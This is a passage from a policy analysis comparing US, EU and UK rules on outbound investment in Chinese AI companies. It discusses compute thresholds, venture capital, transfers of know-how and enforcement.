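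Investors would still need to establish whether a company is Chinese and whether it develops AI at all, which limits the rule's simplicity. Jason Chipman, a partner at WilmerHale, told Wiseman and Tang that the rule "will require more substantial compliance programs to manage risk." Law firms sell advice on such programmes, so he has an interest in predicting this, but the forecast is plausible. A fund that buys into a chain of Chinese clinics currently has little reason to ask about AI, but under the proposed rule it would have to find out whether the clinics had built their own appointment assistant.

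Foreign companies with Chinese founders would add to the legal work. A lawyer can count shares and board seats, but to decide whether somebody can direct a company's management "otherwise", the lawyer has to read every contract and ask how the company actually makes decisions. Some funds will avoid Chinese founders abroad altogether, because a wrong answer could cost them twice the value of the deal.

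Earlier comments suggest how business groups are likely to respond. In its letter on the 2024 draft, the US-China Business Council (2024) asked the Treasury to publish factual, technical criteria for prohibited AI systems. If the Treasury used thresholds, the council wanted them revised regularly so that they covered only the most advanced applications. It also proposed a licensing system to let Americans invest in Chinese companies that could show they did not divert technology to other uses. The Treasury has instead removed the thresholds and included the least advanced applications along with the most advanced.

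The Investment Company Institute, which represents American mutual funds, reviewed the first six months of the 2025 rule in a letter to the Treasury Department. According to FindKnowDo's *ICI Urges Treasury to Refine Outbound Investment Rules*, the institute asked for clear, predictable and workable rules. Its members mostly buy listed shares, so the flat ban should trouble them less than venture funds.

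The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) objected to the 2024 draft because the United States was acting alone. A wider ban strengthens this objection. If a Shenzhen software company offers nothing unusual and has nothing to hide, investors from Singapore or the Gulf can easily replace an American fund. The American fund then loses a deal, while the company loses little.

No one knows how often the ban would stop a harmless investment. American venture investment in China had already shrunk before the 2025 rule, and the Chinese government now rejects some of it. The wider ban may therefore do only modest direct harm, but for the same reason it may prevent little further transfer of know-how.

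Weak enforcement could reduce both. The Treasury would have to monitor most of China's technology industry instead of a limited group of developers, and its last reported request was for seven new staff. Ryan Majerus, a former trade official now at the law firm King & Spalding, told Wiseman and Tang that the proposal was an early step towards a programme with "more teeth". If nobody enforced a ban on all AI systems, it would mainly restrict the large, careful funds that employ compliance lawyers, while small investors might not know it existed.

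### What Washington would stop learning

The ban would also deprive the government of information. If every covered AI investment becomes illegal, investors will stop filing notices about AI developers. Officials would no longer learn from these notices which young developers American investors find promising, or who else is backing them.

American investors would also lose a source of knowledge. Akcigit and colleagues found evidence that investors learn from start-ups. This may not apply to Americans investing in China, but there is more reason to learn from Chinese companies now than when the Treasury wrote the 2025 rule. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in 2026, and Chinese developers had to find ways to train with fewer advanced chips. An American on the board of such a company might learn things that it does not publish.

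Supporters can reply that anyone can study the methods that DeepSeek and its rivals publish, although a board member also hears about failed experiments and future plans. Americans would probably learn more than they taught at a leading developer, but less than they taught at a start-up whose founders had no management experience.

The department could keep receiving some of this information by leaving less sensitive AI developers in the notifiable tier. Rhodium Group had expected it to do this with biotechnology, so that officials could learn about the investments before deciding which ones to ban. CSET recommended a similar approach for AI in 2023.

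## European plans to review outbound investment

The European Union has so far been collecting data before deciding what to restrict, roughly as CSET recommended to Washington in 2023. In January 2025 the European Commission asked the 27 member states to review their investors' deals abroad in AI, semiconductors and quantum technology, but not to block any of them. A fund in Paris can therefore still buy a large stake in a Chinese AI developer, join its board and advise its founders, provided no American controls the fund.

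### From a shared concern to a request for data

The European Union began working on outbound investment policy at about the same time as the United States. In March 2023, five months before Biden signed his order, he and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said they shared an interest in keeping their companies' capital, expertise and knowledge from strengthening the armed forces and intelligence services of strategic rivals. In June the Commission published an economic security strategy that listed technology leakage among the main risks to the Union and promised to examine outbound investment. A month later the Commission set up an expert group of its own and national officials.

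The group found that member states did not systematically gather data on individual outbound deals, or review them in a way that could reveal a security risk, according to *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2025/63 of 15 January 2025 on reviewing outbound investments* (2025). In a white paper of 24 January 2024, the European Commission proposed that member states start monitoring such deals and invited comments. Respondents agreed on the need to assess the risks.

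The Dutch trade minister told parliament that the white paper raised the option of examining research cooperation and the movement of highly specialised staff as well as investment (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg*, 2024). The 2025 American rule leaves both largely unrestricted. The Dutch government opposed adding them because it already had separate policies on research security, export controls and skilled migration.

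The Dutch government had wanted other policies to deal with the know-how that people carry, but two years later those policies had proved hard to extend. In *Nationale Veiligheid* (2026), an April letter to parliament, ministers reported that they had considered a legal duty to screen knowledge workers at sensitive technology companies. They decided against it for the time being because the group was very large and they doubted that screening would be effective, workable or proportionate. They also ended a pilot scheme for judging whether employers that sponsor skilled migrants posed a risk to Dutch know-how.

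### Which AI companies the review covers

The Recommendation covers "any technology or know-how" related to certain generative AI systems. A system counts if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, trained it to a significant extent on biological or genomic data, or designed it for use in biotechnology, space or defence.

The United States also uses 10^25 as its threshold for a ban, but the Treasury collects notices about much smaller models and covers many systems that are not generative. The European and American scopes give quite different results when applied to Chinese companies.

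| Company a fund might back before it lists | 2025 American rule | European Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, judged by V4-Pro's pre-training | Notifiable | Outside, unless it designs a model for a listed field |
| Zhipu, judged by GLM-5's pre-training | Prohibited, because of the Entity List | Outside, on the same condition |
| BioMap, which trains protein models | Notifiable | Covered |
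| A maker of face-recognition systems for mass surveillance | Prohibited | Outside, because the systems are not generative |

If European officials counted only pre-training, they could therefore review a stake in BioMap without being notified of one in DeepSeek. Yet DeepSeek used more than 15 times as much compute for V4-Pro as BioMap used for its largest published protein model. The review would also not cover a European fund that wanted to teach a promising young developer how to train its first large model, as long as the developer did not work on biology, space or defence.

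The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Fiche* (2025), an assessment that the minister sent to parliament, welcomed the Commission's decision to define the technologies more narrowly than in the white paper, since this made the review easier to carry out.

The Commission also dropped biotechnology, the fourth technology in the white paper, as a separate field. Mondaq's *European Commission urges Member States to review outbound investments*, a law-firm commentary, said the Commission was apparently copying the American scope. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs instead cited discussions in the expert group, replies to the white paper and the administrative burden. The Dutch account is probably better informed, because the Netherlands took part in the group, although the American example may have influenced the group's discussions. If the US Treasury adds biotechnology, as it proposed in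 October 2026, the American and European lists will diverge.

### Which deals it covers

The Recommendation lists mergers, joint ventures, new businesses abroad, and purchases of shares that let the investor take an effective part in managing or controlling a company. It also lists venture capital and contractual transfers of assets, and its treatment of these addresses the concern about know-how more directly than the American rule does.

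The European definition of venture capital covers money linked to intangible benefits, and gives nearly the same examples as Biden's order. The investor must also have expertise in one of the three technologies or have backed companies in them before. The American rule uses legal rights, such as the right to appoint a director, to identify investors who are likely to help, while the European definition depends on the help itself.

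Such a vague definition would be a poor basis for a ban with criminal penalties, because lawyers could not tell clients exactly when encouragement becomes managerial assistance. It does much less harm in a review without penalties.

A transfer of assets can include intellectual property or "specific know-how" that a company passes on under a contract. The assets must be necessary for starting or running a business and form an identifiable part of the company's operations. If a Munich developer of very large models licensed its training software and methods to a new business in Shanghai without buying shares, the Recommendation calls for German officials to review the transfer. The US Treasury's investment programme would not cover the same licence from an American company, although export controls might apply. Neither programme would cover free advice from one of the Munich engineers to the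 Shanghai founders.

The review leaves out bank lending, underwriting, and non-controlling investments made only for a financial return. It includes investments that Europeans make through subsidiaries or vehicles outside the EU.

The European Commission named no country of concern, so a French company's new laboratory in California is formally within the scope, as is one in Beijing. Cleary Gottlieb's *The EU Commission Urges Member States to Review Outbound Investments* notes that this differs from the American programme, although governments may concentrate on countries they consider risky. The Commission suggested looking at a country's past behaviour, including violations of the United Nations Charter. Naming no country makes the policy easier to defend as even-handed, but officials have to decide for themselves which countries to focus on.

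### What officials should ask about know-how

On the Treasury's notification form, American investors report mainly on money, control and the company's activities. The European list also includes any contracts for research and development, intellectual property licensing or the movement of key personnel that form part of the investment. If a Dutch fund put €10 million into a Shenzhen company within the review's scope and agreed to send it a senior engineer for a year, the Dutch review should record both, whereas an American fund making the same deal would not have to mention the engineer in its notice.

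The European Commission then asks officials to assess each deal individually, considering how mature the technology is, whether the destination country already has it, and who might be trying to acquire it. More generally, the review should establish whether European investments speed up the development of critical technologies in countries that could use them against the Union. These are the right questions for a policy about know-how, because an investor who teaches a Chinese company something it could easily have learned from a Chinese fund adds little risk. Neither Biden's order nor the 2025 rule requires anyone to determine whether the company in a particular deal could easily have learned the same things elsewhere.

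The review covers deals completed since 1 January 2021, and governments may go further back for deals that particularly worry them. This period includes four years before the 2025 American rule took effect and almost a year and a half afterwards. If the records are good enough, they could show whether Europeans made more investments in Chinese AI once Americans faced restrictions. The rule would not necessarily be the cause of any increase, because DeepSeek's success in early 2025 also made investors more interested in China.

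The quality of the records depends largely on investors' cooperation. The Recommendation is not binding, and although member states may make reporting compulsory, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs noted that the text gives them no legal basis for this. The Dutch government planned to begin with figures from the central bank and the national statistics office, then ask companies for information voluntarily. In 2024 its trade minister had told the lower house of parliament that a solid legal basis was essential because companies would be handing over commercially sensitive information. Without one, a fund could decline to report that it had sent engineers to a Chinese military supplier.

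### The member states' reports

The Recommendation set deadlines of 15 July 2025 for progress reports and 30 June 2026 for full reports, including the results of the review. Cleary Gottlieb's *The EU Commission Urges Member States to Review Outbound Investments* (2025) also gives the June date. A European Commission press notice gave 31 March 2026 instead, but the text in the Official Journal, where the Union publishes its legal acts, is authoritative.

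Member states submitted their interim reports in July 2025, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). It is unclear what the full reports found, or whether every government submitted one. Dechert's lawyers, writing shortly before the June deadline, knew of no public details about a possible European screening mechanism. They thought such a mechanism might list sensitive activities and leave its exact scope to member states.

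Cleary Gottlieb expected the Commission to postpone any decision until at least the second half of 2026, after it had discussed the reports with member states in the expert group. It is also unclear whether the Commission has reached a view since July.

The European Commission's communication of 3 December 2025, *Strengthening EU economic security*, suggests that outbound investment was not among the Commission's most urgent concerns. It included the Recommendation in a long list of existing tools and announced no new measure on outbound investment. The Commission was more worried about shortages of critical materials, foreign control of infrastructure and hostile purchases of European companies. To counter such purchases, it said it would explore a pilot scheme to identify vulnerable start-ups and steer them towards European investors.

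The same communication treats foreign investment as a way for Europe to obtain know-how. The Commission wants to encourage foreign companies to share technology when they invest in Europe, for example in electric cars, where Chinese companies are strong. The Commission therefore seems to accept the American premise that investment transfers know-how, but its plans for attracting know-how are more developed than its plans for keeping it in Europe.

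The European Union has moved much further on inbound investment. The European Commission's *EU strengthens its foreign investment screening framework* (2026) announced rules that require every member state to screen it. A 2019 regulation had let governments choose whether to do so. If outbound investment rules developed the same way, a Union-wide requirement would still be years away.

### Why the Union moves slowly

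Dechert attributes the slow progress to member states still being mainly responsible for investment policy. This is a simplification, because the Union has exclusive power over trade policy, which includes foreign direct investment. But the treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. A ban on investing in Chinese AI companies would involve both trade policy and national security, so governments would probably argue over who may decide. Even the new inbound rules leave the final decision on each deal to the country receiving the investment, as A&O Shearman's *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul* explains.

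The treaties also protect the free movement of capital, including investments outside the Union. A German fund that wants to invest in Shanghai therefore has a protection under European law that an American fund lacks under American law. Governments may restrict capital to protect public security, but they must show that the restriction is necessary and proportionate. A Union law that reduces the free movement of capital to other countries can also require unanimity among the governments, which would allow any one of them to block it. Wolters Kluwer's *EU Commission's New Outbound Investment Recommendation* warns that even the Recommendation's move towards regulation may undermine the free movement of capital.

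These rules help explain why the Commission wants evidence before it proposes restrictions. Biden could act on a finding that China had the ability to exploit American investments, but a European government that banned a deal might have to convince a court that the deal posed a genuine threat.

The evidence is hard to collect. The Dutch minister told the Tweede Kamer that officials find financial transactions harder to trace than goods, partly because the money does not always go directly from the investor to its destination. Central banks and statistics offices do not collect their figures to identify security risks, so the figures may, for example, include a €50 million transfer from Amsterdam to Shanghai without recording that three engineers moved there as well.

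The Dutch position is the best documented of any government's. The Netherlands supports examining the risks but wants proof of specific dangers before anyone adopts new measures, and would use existing tools first. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs saw an apparent consensus among member states that measures should rest on reliable and complete data. Germany acknowledged in its China strategy of July 2023 that outbound investment measures could be an important addition to existing controls, much as the G7 had in May, but it did not announce a scheme of its own.

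Dutch members of parliament were less united. The left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA group wanted more control over strategic investments but doubted that officials could achieve it while so much capital passed through tax havens. The liberal VVD worried about the burden on companies and the business climate for start-ups.

Companies may not be ready to help governments review outbound investment. The Dutch government reported that almost half of 90 surveyed businesses in key technologies or vital services had not heard of the concept of economic security. About 90 percent recognised that they faced economic security risks, but many were doing little about those connected with investments and takeovers. A company that has never considered whether its investment could leak know-how is unlikely to give the government a useful account of it.

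### British powers over outgoing technology

Britain has no separate outbound programme, but its National Security and Investment Act 2021 can cover some outbound deals. The Act lets the government review a transaction in which someone gains control of a company or an asset, and block it or attach conditions, whether or not the buyer is foreign.

The government confirmed in 2024 guidance that the Act can apply to outward investment. The assets it covers include ideas, information and techniques with economic value, such as source code, algorithms and trade secrets. If a Cambridge company put its training software into a joint venture in Shanghai, ministers could review the transfer. They could also review a British investor's purchase of a foreign company if that company operated in Britain or supplied customers there.

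Ministers first used the Act to block a transaction in July 2022, when they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology over concerns about possible military uses. The deal involved no share purchase by the company or investment by the university. A comparable American licence would fall outside the 2025 rule, so in this respect the British powers come closer to controlling know-how itself.

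The Act's powers are less useful for controlling the help a venture investor gives. If a London fund buys a fifth of a Beijing start-up that has no operations or customers in Britain, the start-up falls outside the Act, and a partner's advice on hiring or strategy would be hard to describe as an acquired asset. Companies also have no duty to notify the government of asset transfers, so officials have to learn of them in some other way.

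### Whether Europeans would take over American deals

American critics have long argued that the restrictions cannot work if the United States acts alone. If a Californian fund has to turn down a Beijing start-up, a Paris fund can buy the same shares, and the start-up still gets its money and an experienced investor on the board. China's reported instruction in April 2026 to refuse unapproved American capital may have helped European investors further, since Bloomberg's account did not mention European capital.

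There is little sign so far that Europeans have made much use of their freedom to invest in Chinese AI companies. Chinese companies and state funds dominated the private funding rounds of the leading developers, and Gulf and South Korean investors were more prominent than Europeans among their foreign backers. A European ban would therefore probably have made little difference to how much money these developers raised. Europeans may have done more deals with smaller start-ups, which get less press coverage, and the member states' reports are the obvious place to look for them.

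Supporters of an American ban can reply that a European fund brings the same money but not the same networks. This argument is strongest for introductions to American customers and to engineers at American laboratories. It is weaker for general management advice and regular attention, which a fund in Berlin can provide just as well as one in California.

Even technical know-how can come from investors outside the United States. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Mistral trains large language models in Paris. A well-connected fund in either city might know engineers who have solved the problems that a Chinese start-up faces. Europe has fewer such engineers than the United States, but a start-up may need only one or two of them.

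European funds can also pass on American know-how, because an American partner at a London firm who is recused from a deal may still advise the founders afterwards. If European governments restricted the investment itself, the partner would have no financial reason to give that advice.

Much of the most valuable European know-how belongs to industrial companies, so a focus on venture capital may miss it. In October 2022 Volkswagen announced that it would invest about €2.4 billion in a partnership with Horizon Robotics, a Beijing company that makes chips and software for automated driving. The plan included a joint venture in which Volkswagen's software unit would hold 60 percent. The European review could cover work on chip design in such a venture, but its AI definition excludes driving systems that are not generative. Volkswagen also wanted Horizon's technology for its cars in China, so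 a ban might have kept as much know-how from the European side as it protected.

Uneven rules could cause the same problem inside the Union. Members of the Dutch liberal party D66 worried that an investor might be unable to make a deal from the Netherlands but able to make it from another member state. The minister told the Tweede Kamer that monitoring would not affect any investor's deals, which is true of the review but does not answer the objection to national bans. A fund that can register in Luxembourg as easily as in Amsterdam could avoid a purely Dutch restriction unless the law also applied to its managers, as the American rule does.

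### American pressure to align

The United States has encouraged Europe to adopt similar measures. In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the European Union and the United States agreed to cooperate on reviews of inbound and outbound investment. The statement did not commit the Union to a ban.

The 2025 rule also gives other countries an incentive to adopt their own restrictions. The Treasury may exempt certain types of transactions involving another country if that country's measures adequately address the same security concerns. An exemption could let American investors again fund a European company that the rule treats as a covered foreign person because most of its spending goes to a Chinese AI subsidiary. A voluntary review that stops no investments seems unlikely to qualify a country for an exemption.

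Matching the American programme would also become harder if the Treasury dropped its compute thresholds as proposed. European governments would then have to restrict investment in thousands of companies that their own review did not cover.
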